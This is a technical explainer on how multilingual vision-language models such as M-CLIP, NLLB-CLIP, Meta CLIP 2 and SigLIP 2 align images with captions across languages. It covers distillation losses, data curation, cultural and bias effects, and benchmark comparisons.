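1. A translation program turns an English caption, such as "A dog on a beach", into one of 68 languages, for example German "Ein Hund am Strand".
2. CLIP's text encoder turns the English caption into a vector. This encoder is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.
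3. A multilingual encoder that has already trained on text in about 100 languages turns the German caption into a vector with the same number of entries.
4. Training adjusts the multilingual encoder to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors.

Write $t(x_i)$ for the teacher's embedding of English caption $i$, $s(x_i^*)$ for the student's embedding of its translation, and $d$ for the number of entries. The loss is

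$$L_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert s(x_i^*) - t(x_i) \rVert^2$$

After training, the student replaces CLIP's text encoder and works with CLIP's original image encoder. Carlsson and colleagues used 3.4 million training examples, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP itself. Small batches are enough because the loss doesn't compare a caption with the others in its batch.

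On 1,000 photographs with translated captions, one M-CLIP model ranked the right image in the top ten for 84.5% of Russian captions, compared with 3.1% for the original CLIP. It also scored 90.1% in English, almost the same as CLIP. Training on more captions narrows the gap with CLIP's English performance. A Swedish-only model's Recall@1 rose from 55.7% with 500,000 training captions to 62.8% with two million, while CLIP scored 64.6% on the English originals. The Swedish test somewhat overstates performance because the same translation program produced the training and test captions.

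Later M-CLIP models, including the two in the search tests above, were trained on seven million captions divided equally among 48 languages. Each caption appeared in only one language, and none appeared in its original English. One of these models still scored slightly higher than CLIP on English captions (92.4% against 91.8%). The student must therefore have linked English to the other languages through its earlier training on text.

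### What a small distance guarantees

CLIP's contrastive loss never compares two texts directly, whereas this loss compares only texts. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the student's German caption ends up at a distance $\varepsilon_{\text{de}}$ from the English target $t$, and its Thai caption at a distance $\varepsilon_{\text{th}}$. The German and Thai captions are then close to each other, even if the training data never paired them:

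$$\lVert s_{\text{de}} - s_{\text{th}} \rVert \le \varepsilon_{\text{de}} + \varepsilon_{\text{th}}$$

The similarity to any image $x$ is also close to the English value:

$$|\,s_{\text{de}} \cdot x - t \cdot x\,| \le \varepsilon_{\text{de}}$$

If the German and Thai captions are at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the English one, their cosine similarity to each other is at least 0.955. Their similarities to an image differ from the English caption's by at most 0.1 and 0.2, respectively, and these differences can still change the ranking of similar photographs.

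Carlsson and colleagues justify training without images by assuming that CLIP gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. Matching pairs often have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, but that is enough for the method, because if an English caption's vector ranks the right photograph first, an exact copy of that vector will too.

The guarantee covers only texts on which the student has a small error, mainly translations of image captions and similar sentences. It also depends on accurate translations. If the program translates "crane" as *Kranich*, the German word for the bird, in a caption about a construction crane, the student learns to match *Kranich* with building sites.

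### When the English model doesn't know the word

Distillation is very useful for any concept the teacher model has learned, as M-CLIP's results with Thai queries for Japanese trains showed. It should also work for the internationally famous dishes and clothes that Gomes and colleagues tested.

Suppose CLIP has seen so few captions with "yali", a Turkish waterside mansion, that it places the word near unrelated words with similar spelling. A student that copies this vector for the Turkish word *yalı* will align the two languages perfectly for this word but return the wrong pictures in both. Training the student on translations of the same caption into 100 more languages would spread the error to all of them. CLIP's image encoder might well be able to tell these mansions from other houses, but the word would not retrieve pictures of them in any of these languages.

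In practice, the Turkish word may never appear in the training captions. They start in English, where a caption is more likely to mention a "waterfront house", and the program will probably translate that as a description. If it does sometimes choose *yalı*, the word inherits the position of a more general English phrase. When several English phrases $t_k$ lead to the same translation with shares $p_k$, the squared distance is smallest at their average:

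$$s = \sum_k p_k\, t_k$$

Similarly, translating "pheasant" as キジ gives the Japanese word the English model's embedding of "pheasant", which probably represents the common species rather than the green one.

The student's earlier training on text, including Turkish websites, can help a little. The student may place *yalı* near words for houses, wood and the Bosphorus, and distillation may connect those words to images. That could produce a reasonable guess, but the student can't learn the building's appearance from text that doesn't describe it.

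Sriratanawilai, Thongwat and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence of what distillation misses. They taught the same multilingual encoder from two teachers, the original CLIP and SigLIP 2, using captions translated into 47 languages. SigLIP 2 had trained on web captions in many languages, but the student copied only its English embeddings. The table shows average Recall@1 (%) for finding an image from a text. WIT is a collection of Wikipedia images with captions, many of which name particular people, places and objects.

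| Test | SigLIP 2 | Student of SigLIP 2 | CLIP | Student of CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XM3600, 36 languages | 46.0 | 55.1 | 5.5 | 43.3 |
| WIT, 11 languages | 45.0 | 35.4 | 23.6 | 35.1 |

On the everyday photographs of XM3600, SigLIP 2's student beat its teacher because it learned to match the teacher's English text representations in languages the teacher handled less well. On WIT, the student scored almost ten points below its teacher. It had probably lost names that SigLIP 2 had learned from captions in other languages. This fits the Japanese fine-tuning results, where translated captions improved ordinary search but made SigLIP 2 worse at recognising Japanese things. WIT's captions also differ from the training captions in other ways, so missing names may explain only part of the loss.

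A teacher that encodes the term well in another language could help in principle. Sriratanawilai and colleagues used SigLIP 2's German and Chinese embeddings as targets. Across seven tests of finding images from text, the student averaged 47.5% with German targets, close to the 49.6% with English ones, but only 30.7% with Chinese targets. They translated the captions into both languages with a small language model, so bad translations may have contributed to the low Chinese score. Neither experiment measured whether the student learned more German or Chinese concepts.

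### Preserving the neighbourhood as well as the point

M-CLIP's loss treats each caption separately. You and colleagues argue that this can leave groups of related texts mixed together, and their model, ToMCLIP, tries to preserve the shape of the teacher's whole embedding space. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{distil}} + \beta L_{\text{topology}} + \gamma L_{\text{distance}}$$

The distance part makes a table of distances between all the captions in a batch, once for the teacher and once for the student, and penalises differences between the two tables. The topology part concerns how the captions form groups. If you draw a circle around each caption's point and gradually enlarge all the circles, nearby points join into groups first, and these groups later merge into larger ones. The loss compares the circle sizes at which these mergers happen for the teacher and the student.

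Rotating all the student's vectors together would not change either of the two new parts of the loss, so ToMCLIP still needs M-CLIP's loss to put the captions in the right places. If M-CLIP's loss reached zero, the two new parts would also be zero, so they can only affect what kind of errors remain when the copy is imperfect.

This may be why the gains are small. Averaged over 13 languages, the model chose the correct CIFAR-100 label 51.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for M-CLIP. Each model was trained only once on the full data, so the 0.6-point difference could be due to chance. With only 1% of the training data, where the copy is worse, the scores were 31.9% and 30.2%. The distances between labels did become more similar in English and Korean, with the average difference falling from 0.39 to 0.31.

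Sriratanawilai and colleagues got a larger improvement by comparing each caption with many others. Their best loss keeps a list of 65,536 recent English embeddings $q_k$ from the teacher. It turns the teacher's similarities to them into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, does the same for the student's similarities to get $r_k$, and minimises

$$-\sum_k p_k \log r_k$$

The student learns which other captions should be close to a given caption, and how close. It averaged 49.6% across the seven image-retrieval tests, compared with 46.6% when trained with M-CLIP's loss. With an ordinary contrastive loss it averaged only 39.8%, perhaps because each batch had just 128 captions to compare.

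This form of distillation also mixed the languages almost completely. The researchers clustered captions and measured how much each cluster was dominated by a single language. For languages in the distillation data, the score fell from 0.75 in SigLIP 2 to 0.34 in the student. The comparison appears to use three languages at a time, in which case perfect mixing would give about 0.33.

Distillation can also improve image retrieval in languages without translated captions, but mostly if the student has already been trained on text in those languages. On a test in 201 languages, retrieval improved by 24.4 points for languages in the distillation data. For the others, it improved by 13.5 points if the student's earlier training included the language and by only 3.7 points if it didn't.

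### Starting from a better multilingual encoder

*NLLB-CLIP* (Visheratin, 2023) takes its text encoder from NLLB, which covers about 200 languages. Visheratin set a budget of $1,000 and used 106,246 images with machine-written English captions, then used NLLB to translate the captions into 200 other languages. Each language had the same number of captions, so Bengali and Spanish had equal weight in training.

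The training keeps the image encoder fixed and uses CLIP's contrastive loss to match each caption with its image. It isn't pure distillation, because the student doesn't copy an English text vector. This could correct a word that CLIP's text encoder had misplaced. But if the machine-written caption calls a *yalı* a house by the water, the student will learn only that description in every language.

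The large version averaged 43.0% Recall@1 over the 36 languages of XM3600. The table compares its results with those of mSigLIP, which was trained on multilingual web data.

| Language | NLLB-CLIP, large | mSigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 45.3 | 55.0 |
| English | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Filipino | 32.5 | 12.9 |
| Hindi | 28.3 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 40.3 | 6.3 |

With the image encoder fixed, the largest NLLB text encoder did worse than smaller ones. Visheratin attributes this to the small training set.

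MEXMA-SigLIP 2, which also starts from an existing multilingual sentence encoder, reaches 62.5% on XM3600 when searching for images. Its image and text encoders both differ from NLLB-CLIP's, so the higher score doesn't show how much the sentence encoder contributes.

*AltCLIP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) returns to copying CLIP's text encoder but adds a second stage of training on image-text pairs. If those pairs include native captions, this stage can teach the model words that the English teacher never learned. Other developers train a separate model, such as Chinese CLIP, on native pairs in a single language. *PEA-Diffusion* (2023) attaches a small network to encoders of both kinds to help an image generator draw non-English cultural concepts.

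### Matching without paired data

*uCLIP* keeps CLIP's two encoders and a multilingual sentence encoder fixed, and trains only two small networks that project the encoders' outputs into a new shared space. This training uses no translated captions or image-text pairs. The two networks have 1.7 million parameters, while M-CLIP trains about 560 million.

The training starts with an English sentence $e$, which goes through both CLIP's text encoder and the multilingual encoder. CLIP then searches a collection of unlabelled images $v_k$ and forms an average in which the best matches count most:

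$$\bar v = \sum_k w_k v_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\cos(e, v_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(e, v_j)/\tau}}$$

The multilingual encoder does the same with a collection of sentences in other languages. If the English sentence is about a sleeping cat, one average mostly contains pictures of sleeping cats and the other mostly contains Czech or Finnish sentences about them. One contrastive loss brings the two averages together, and another brings together the two versions of the English sentence. The method also adds random noise to the vectors. Without it, Recall@10 for finding captions on a translated test fell from 53.2% to 32.6%.

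The researchers tested Czech, Finnish, Croatian, Hungarian and Romanian. On XM3600, uCLIP had an average Recall@10 of 71.8% for finding captions from images, compared with 64.3% for M-CLIP. M-CLIP was better at finding images from captions, with 77.5% against uCLIP's 70.4%.

"Unpaired" describes only this last stage of training. The multilingual sentence encoder had already learned from translated sentences, so much of the alignment between languages existed before this stage. The researchers also left out Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and other XM3600 languages that the encoder doesn't support. uCLIP shows that an aligned text encoder can be connected to images with few resources, but it doesn't show how to align a language that has no translations. It also uses CLIP's English text encoder to choose the images, so a concept missing from that encoder's training remains hard to match with images.

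### Using images as the bridge

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025) asked whether shared images could replace translated text altogether. Image captions are easier to collect than professional translations because people can describe a photograph in their own language without knowing any other.

They used 118,000 images with captions in English, Spanish, Japanese and Hindi. Each image had a caption in only one of the four languages, so training never compared a sentence with its translation. For comparison, they trained the same text encoder directly on pairs of English captions and their translations. They then gave each model sentences in 203 languages and checked whether the closest of 1,012 English sentences was the right translation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

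| Training | All 203 languages | Quechua |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original encoder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Images with English captions | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| Images with captions in four languages | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| The same, with Quechua added | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| Translated text pairs, without Quechua | 62.2 | 13.1 |

Images evidently link languages well, though somewhat less well than translations do. The Quechua result is the most interesting because the text encoder had never seen the language in earlier training. Adding Quechua captions raised accuracy on it from 18.0% to 29.2%, while the overall average fell by about five points. Krasner and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant, so the other languages had fewer captions, which may explain the fall. The model trained on text pairs scored 13.1% on Quechua, but comparing that with 29.2% isn't fair because it had no Quechua translations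 to learn from.

Sriratanawilai and colleagues also found that text was the better training target. When their student copied the teacher's image embeddings instead of its English text embeddings, its average score for finding images fell from 49.1% to 37.3%. A translated caption gives only one of the many descriptions that fit an image.

Images can teach a model what a word means without going through English, but neither experiment tested this advantage. A Turkish speaker could photograph a *yalı* and name it in Turkish, and the text and image encoders could both learn from the pair. Krasner and colleagues used English captions translated by Google Translate, so their data contained no such local knowledge. In a smaller test with German, captions by native speakers and machine translations aligned the languages about equally well (94.6% and 94.1%), but that test measured how well sentences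 match their translations, not knowledge of German things.

### Copying English stereotypes

A student that copies the English encoder perfectly also copies its biases. If the student's vector for the Finnish translation of "a photo of a trustworthy person" equals the English vector, each portrait gets the same score in Finnish as in English. Any tendency to score women or members of some ethnic group lower in English then appears in Finnish too.

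Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, looked for such effects in M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA, a model adapted with translated captions. They used two sets of portraits, with 10,954 and 4,934 images, and prompts in ten languages about crime, trustworthiness and power. If two groups have positive scores $p_A$ and $p_B$ for a prompt, the skew between them is

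$$\text{Skew}(A,B) = \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{\min(p_A, p_B)}$$

They conclude that NLLB-CLIP's shared encoder carries English gender stereotypes into Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender, while more loosely connected encoders mostly avoid this. They report an average gender skew for crime in these languages of 3.11 for NLLB-CLIP and 0.06 for M-CLIP.

These averages don't match the paper's results for individual languages. On the larger set of portraits, the results average 0.32 for NLLB-CLIP and 0.51 for M-CLIP, which reverses the order. On the smaller set, they average 0.28 for NLLB-CLIP and 0.13 for M-CLIP. The claim that all three models have more gender bias than English CLIP doesn't match all of the results either. For crime prompts in English, the listed skew on the larger set is 0.07 for NLLB-CLIP and 1.19 for the CLIP model with an image encoder of the same size.

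The explanation is also doubtful. M-CLIP has one encoder for all its languages and learns by copying English vectors, so its languages don't seem loosely connected. The skew measure is unstable when scores are low. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 give a skew of 2, while 0.41 and 0.43 give 0.05. NLLB-CLIP's listed racial skew for crime is 2.6 in English and 17.3 in Finnish, and copying English associations wouldn't make them almost seven times stronger. The audit gives good reason to check each language separately, but it doesn't establish that shared encoders spread English stereotypes.

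The risk still follows from how distillation works, and translation can add to it. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" both become *O bir doktor*. If 80% of the English captions behind that sentence say "he", the squared loss is lowest when the Turkish sentence's vector is 0.8 of the "he" vector plus 0.2 of the "she" vector. An image search using the Turkish sentence would then favour pictures of men, even though the sentence doesn't mention gender.

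Training on each language's own captions wouldn't remove stereotypes, since those captions contain stereotypes too. With distillation, at least many of them come from a single source, the English encoder. Developers who reduce a bias there can repeat the distillation and should see an improvement in every language. If the model had learned its biases from Turkish and Finnish captions instead, they would have to look for them in each language separately.

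## Training on captions from the whole web

Developers can avoid going through English by training the image and text encoders together on captions from websites in many languages, so that the model learns a word such as *yalı* directly from its own images. But these captions are noisy, unevenly spread across languages, and must share the model's limited capacity with English captions.

### Choosing pairs by the words in their captions

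Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe how they trained Meta CLIP 2 from scratch on public web data, without translating captions or copying another model. They also did without similarity filtering, which tends to drop non-English pairs. Their selection depends on the words in each caption:

1. They drew up a list of concepts for each language. The entries are words and two-word phrases from Wikipedia in 329 languages, titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNets in 31 languages.
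2. A program detects a caption's language and looks for entries from that language's list. Separate lists help because *mit* means "with" in German but can be a university in English.
3. The program counts how many captions contain each entry.
4. It keeps every pair whose caption contains a rare entry, and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose entry $k$ occurs in $n_k$ captions and the language's threshold is $t$. Each entry in a caption gives the pair a separate chance of staying, so

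$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_k \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_k}\right)\right)$$

An earlier English version of the method used a threshold of 170,000, so a word that occurs in 17 million captions gives each of them only a 1% chance of being kept. But if the caption also contains an entry with fewer than 170,000 occurrences, the method always keeps the pair. For example, it would keep "A dog outside a yali" because of *yali*, if that word is on the list, whereas a similarity filter might reject the pair because of the same word.

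A threshold of 170,000 is too high for a smaller language. If its word for *dog* occurred in 170,000 captions, all of them would be kept, and common things would crowd out rare ones. In English, entries below the threshold account for about 6% of all matches, so Chuang and colleagues set every other language's threshold so that entries below it account for the same share.

This method doesn't check whether the caption describes the image, so it would also keep a photo of a hotel lobby captioned with *yalı*. It can't add pairs to a language that has few. It drops captions that match no entry, which probably does more harm in languages with a small Wikipedia.

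In tests with a small model, the balancing mostly helped English accuracy. Training on all languages with one merged list gave 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet, versus 67.5% for English data alone. Using a separate list and threshold for each language raised it to 64.7%. Accuracy on Babel-ImageNet, which uses translated ImageNet labels, rose only from 31.2% to 31.5%. Lower thresholds probably removed many common non-English pairs, leaving more of the training for English.

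The same small model also allows a direct comparison of two tokenisers on the same training data. It scored 26.1% on Babel-ImageNet with SigLIP 2's tokeniser, which has 256,000 entries, and 32.7% with one that has 900,000. The way a tokeniser splits words therefore matters even when the data doesn't change, although a larger vocabulary also gives the model more parameters.

### The curse of multilinguality

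Adding languages to a model's training usually lowers its scores in English, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. mSigLIP, for example, is 1.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than SigLIP, its English-only counterpart. Possible reasons are that the model trains on fewer English examples and that it is too small to learn all the languages well.

English captions make up 44% of Chuang and colleagues' data, so a model that sees 13 billion examples in total sees fewer than six billion English ones. To bring the English examples back up to 13 billion, they enlarged the batches, multiplying the total by $1/0.44 \approx 2.3$ to reach 29 billion. They also compared two model sizes, L/14 and the larger H/14.

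The table shows the results in percent. The XM3600 column gives Recall@1 for retrieving captions from images. CVQA (Culturally-diverse Multilingual Visual Question Answering) has multiple-choice questions in both English and local languages. The Babel-ImageNet scores are averages over 280 languages, so they are not comparable with the 100-language results above.

| Model | Captions | Examples (billions) | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | XM3600 | CVQA, local language |
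|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | English | 13 | 79.5 | – | – | – |
| L/14 | All languages | 29 | 78.8 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| H/14 | English | 13 | 80.4 | – | – | – |
| H/14 | Non-English | 17 | 71.4 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
| H/14 | All languages | 13 | 79.5 | 47.1 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| H/14 | All languages | 29 | 81.3 | 50.2 | 64.3 | 57.4 |

The curse disappears only with both the larger model and 29 billion examples. The smaller model loses 0.7 points on ImageNet even with 29 billion examples. The larger model loses 0.9 points with 13 billion examples but gains 0.9 with 29 billion. Chuang and colleagues report this gain as a rise from 80.5% to 81.3%, using an older English model as the baseline. The average over 26 English tests also rose, from 72.6% to 74.5%.

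But the winning model was also trained more than twice as much as the English one. Chuang and colleagues did not train an English-only model on 29 billion examples, and such a model might have improved too. Their results show that adding other languages need not harm English performance if the model gets extra training, but not that this is a better use of computation than more training on English.

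English captions also help the other languages. The non-English model and the best model saw about the same number of non-English examples, but the best model's XM3600 score is 4.4 points higher. English is one of the 36 languages in that average, so improvement on English can account for at most 2.8 of those points. On Babel-ImageNet, where the texts are single labels, the difference is only 0.3 points.

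The best model answered 61.5% of the CVQA questions correctly in English and 57.4% in the local languages. The images are the same, so most of the gap is probably because the model processes the local languages less well. SigLIP 2 scored 58.5% in English and 49.0% in the local languages.

Global data helped far more with landmarks than with household objects, as Pouget and colleagues also found. With 13 billion examples in each case, switching from English captions to captions in all languages raised landmark accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8%. Accuracy on the household objects in Dollar Street stayed at 37.2%, and more than doubling the amount of training raised it only to 37.9%.

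### SigLIP 2's compromise

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) took 90% of its training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The pairs came from Google's WebLI collection, which has 12 billion captions in 109 languages. The model processed 40 billion examples during training, so about four billion came from non-English pages. The best Meta CLIP 2 model in the table processed about 17 billion non-English captions.

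Its main loss turns every combination of an image and a text in the batch into a separate yes-or-no question. With $z_{ij} = 1$ for a matching pair and $-1$ for any other, it is

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(s_{ij}/\tau + b)}}$$

The learned offset $b$ accounts for nearly all image-caption combinations being mismatches. Unlike CLIP's loss, this loss treats each combination independently. Neither loss compares captions with each other.

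Other tasks train the image encoder further. For some of them, a decoder used only during training writes captions and locates the objects they mention. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to produce similar features for part of an image and for the whole, and to predict the features of hidden patches. These tasks help the model locate things in an image, but they don't link one language to another.

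SigLIP 2 scores 83.4% on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for an mSigLIP of the same size. On XM3600 it scores lower than mSigLIP, with 57.5% against 62.8% for finding captions and 48.1% against 50.0% for finding images. This is still a good result for a model with so little non-English data, and its score for finding captions is far above the 22.8% of an English-only SigLIP. Chuang and colleagues found a similar gap between SigLIP 2 and mSigLIP on Babel-ImageNet, with scores of 40.8% and 46.4%.

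Tschannen and colleagues included the non-English pages partly to reduce bias by making the images more culturally diverse. They also filtered the data to balance how often men and women appear and which occupations they appear with. The filters seem to have worked. When required to link random objects to either men or women, one version of the older SigLIP linked them to men more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for the corresponding SigLIP 2 model.

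The geographic results are mixed. With ten examples per region, the same SigLIP 2 model correctly identified the region of 44.4% of GeoDE photographs, up from 36.2%. Its accuracy on Dollar Street objects rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the largest gap between income groups hardly shrank, from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Landmark accuracy rose by 7.8 points at this size but fell by 8.5 in a larger version. The loss, the data and the filters all changed between the two generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the non-English pages.

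### How translations end up close together

Contrastive training moves a text's embedding only along directions given by images. For CLIP's loss, if we ignore the rescaling to length 1, each training step moves the embedding of text $i$ in the direction

$$2x_i - \sum_k (p_{ki} + q_{ki})\,x_k$$

Here, $p_{ki}$ is the probability assigned to text $i$ when image $k$ is matched against all the texts, and $q_{ki}$ is the probability assigned to image $k$ when text $i$ is matched against all the images. Training moves text $i$ towards its own image and away from other images it resembles too much. Other texts affect these probabilities, but the update doesn't move text $i$ directly towards or away from them.

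Training therefore moves two words that accompany the same kinds of images in similar directions, and they end up close together. Shared spellings and shared parameters also link the languages. Captions in several languages train the same tokens when they contain a word such as *paella*. When the text encoder learns from German captions how to combine an adjective with a noun, training changes weights that also process English.

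The model trained only on non-English captions shows how strong these indirect links are. It classified 71.4% of ImageNet's images correctly from English labels. Some of this accuracy must come from English words inside non-English captions, and some from English captions that the language detector misclassified. On landmarks it scored 68.6%, well above the 52.8% of the model trained on English. Many landmarks keep their local name in English, as the *Sagrada Família* does, so Spanish captions can teach the English name directly.

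Chuang and colleagues also report a measure called alignment, but it concerns images and texts, not languages. They used 5,000 image-text pairs that they had held out from training. In its usual form, the measure is the average squared distance between an image and its caption:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i s_{ii}$$

A second measure, uniformity, is lower when the image embeddings spread more evenly over the available space. Meta CLIP 2 did well on both alignment and uniformity, and better overall than mSigLIP and SigLIP 2. The test pairs came from its developers' own collection, which may have given it an advantage. Alignment also depends on raw cosine similarities, whose typical values vary with the loss used in training.

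Each test image has only one caption, so neither measure can detect the gaps between languages that Han and colleagues found in Meta CLIP 2.

### Learning a culture from generated pictures

Even the whole web may contain too few pictures of a rare thing, or the captions may leave out what makes it distinctive. In *CultureCLIP*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps with synthetic data. They give the example of two elderly Chinese deities whom CLIP often confuses. A red thread identifies Yuelao, the god of love, and an alchemy furnace identifies Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch.

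A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, collected concepts from 229 countries in eight categories, including cuisine, clothing and architecture. It matched each concept with a "twin" that looks similar but has a different cultural meaning, and wrote captions that mention the details distinguishing the two. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, then generated the images.

The training loss treats the twins' captions as additional wrong answers. For an image $I_i$ with caption $T_i$, and with $T'_k$ for the captions of the twins, one part of it is

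$$-\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,\,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(I_i,\,T_k)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(I_i,\,T'_k)/\tau}}$$

In ordinary training, a batch would rarely contain both deities, so the model could succeed without detecting the thread or the furnace. CultureCLIP applies the same loss to the names of the concepts. Huang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged.

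The model was tested on three sets of images from different cultures and had to choose the right description for each image. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Model | GlobalRG-Grounding | GlobalRG-Retrieval | CROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned on captions, without twins or concept names | 67.0 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| CultureCLIP | 69.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 |

CultureCLIP gains 5.5, 0.4 and 4.2 points over CLIP, but fine-tuning on the generated pictures and captions alone provides more than half of the first gain and all of the third. The first gain also depends on how the loss weights captions and concept names, and it shrinks to about two points with more weight on captions. The benefit of contrasting twins is therefore uncertain.

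A model may also learn little about a culture from generated pictures. Human experts rated a sample of the images for cultural accuracy from 1 to 5. Pictures of daily life averaged 4.1, but art and architecture averaged only 2.9. The automatic judge that filtered the images gave these two categories 4.1 and 4.0, so it missed many of the faults. Filtering out low-scoring images raised accuracy on the first test by only 0.2 points.

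An image generator also learns from captioned pictures. If few of them named a *yalı*, it may draw an ordinary villa by the sea, and a model trained on that image would attach the name to the wrong kind of building. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images may differ from real ones. They also worked with the English CLIP, so their results don't cover other languages.

### The strongest models of 2026

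*Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) compared open models under the same conditions in November 2026. Clipstral is a CLIP-style model from the French company Mistral, trained on image-caption pairs from a pool of about 7.6 billion. Its text encoder started out as a language model. The comparison also includes two other new models, Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) and an Alibaba model described in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

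The XM3600 column shows the average Recall@1 over all 36 languages and both search directions. VisualNews tests searches between news photographs and English captions, most of which name particular people, places or events. Country211 tests whether a model can match a photograph to the name of the country where it was taken. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | XM3600 | VisualNews | Country211 |
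|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8B | 8.1 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 29.8 |
| Clipstral | 1.2 | 59.7 | 87.6 | 48.3 |
| Meta CLIP 2, largest | 3.6 | 56.6 | 88.5 | 56.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.4 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 22.8 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.9 | 49.8 | 82.6 | 37.7 |

Qwen3-VL-Embedding scores highest on XM3600. It adapts a generative vision-language model that already handles more than 30 languages, and it uses a single network for both images and text. Much of its training data is synthetic, with a larger Qwen model generating the search queries and answers. Size explains a good part of its lead, since the two-billion-parameter version scores 55.0%, less than the smaller Clipstral.

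The comparison leaves out models available only as online services, such as Google's Gemini Embedding 2. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model on pairs of texts as well as on images and texts, so its loss does compare texts directly. It scored 85.4 on tests of finding a sentence's translation, compared with 79.3 for its text-only predecessor. Training on images therefore doesn't have to weaken the alignment between languages.

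The ranking changes when the task depends on names. Meta CLIP 2 outperforms all the 2026 models in the table on VisualNews and Country211, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding identifies the country only about half as often as Meta CLIP 2 does. Web captions are full of names, and Meta CLIP 2's selection method is designed to keep the rare ones, which may explain its advantage. Both tests use English, so they don't show whether the model matches images to *Deutschland* as well as to *Germany*.
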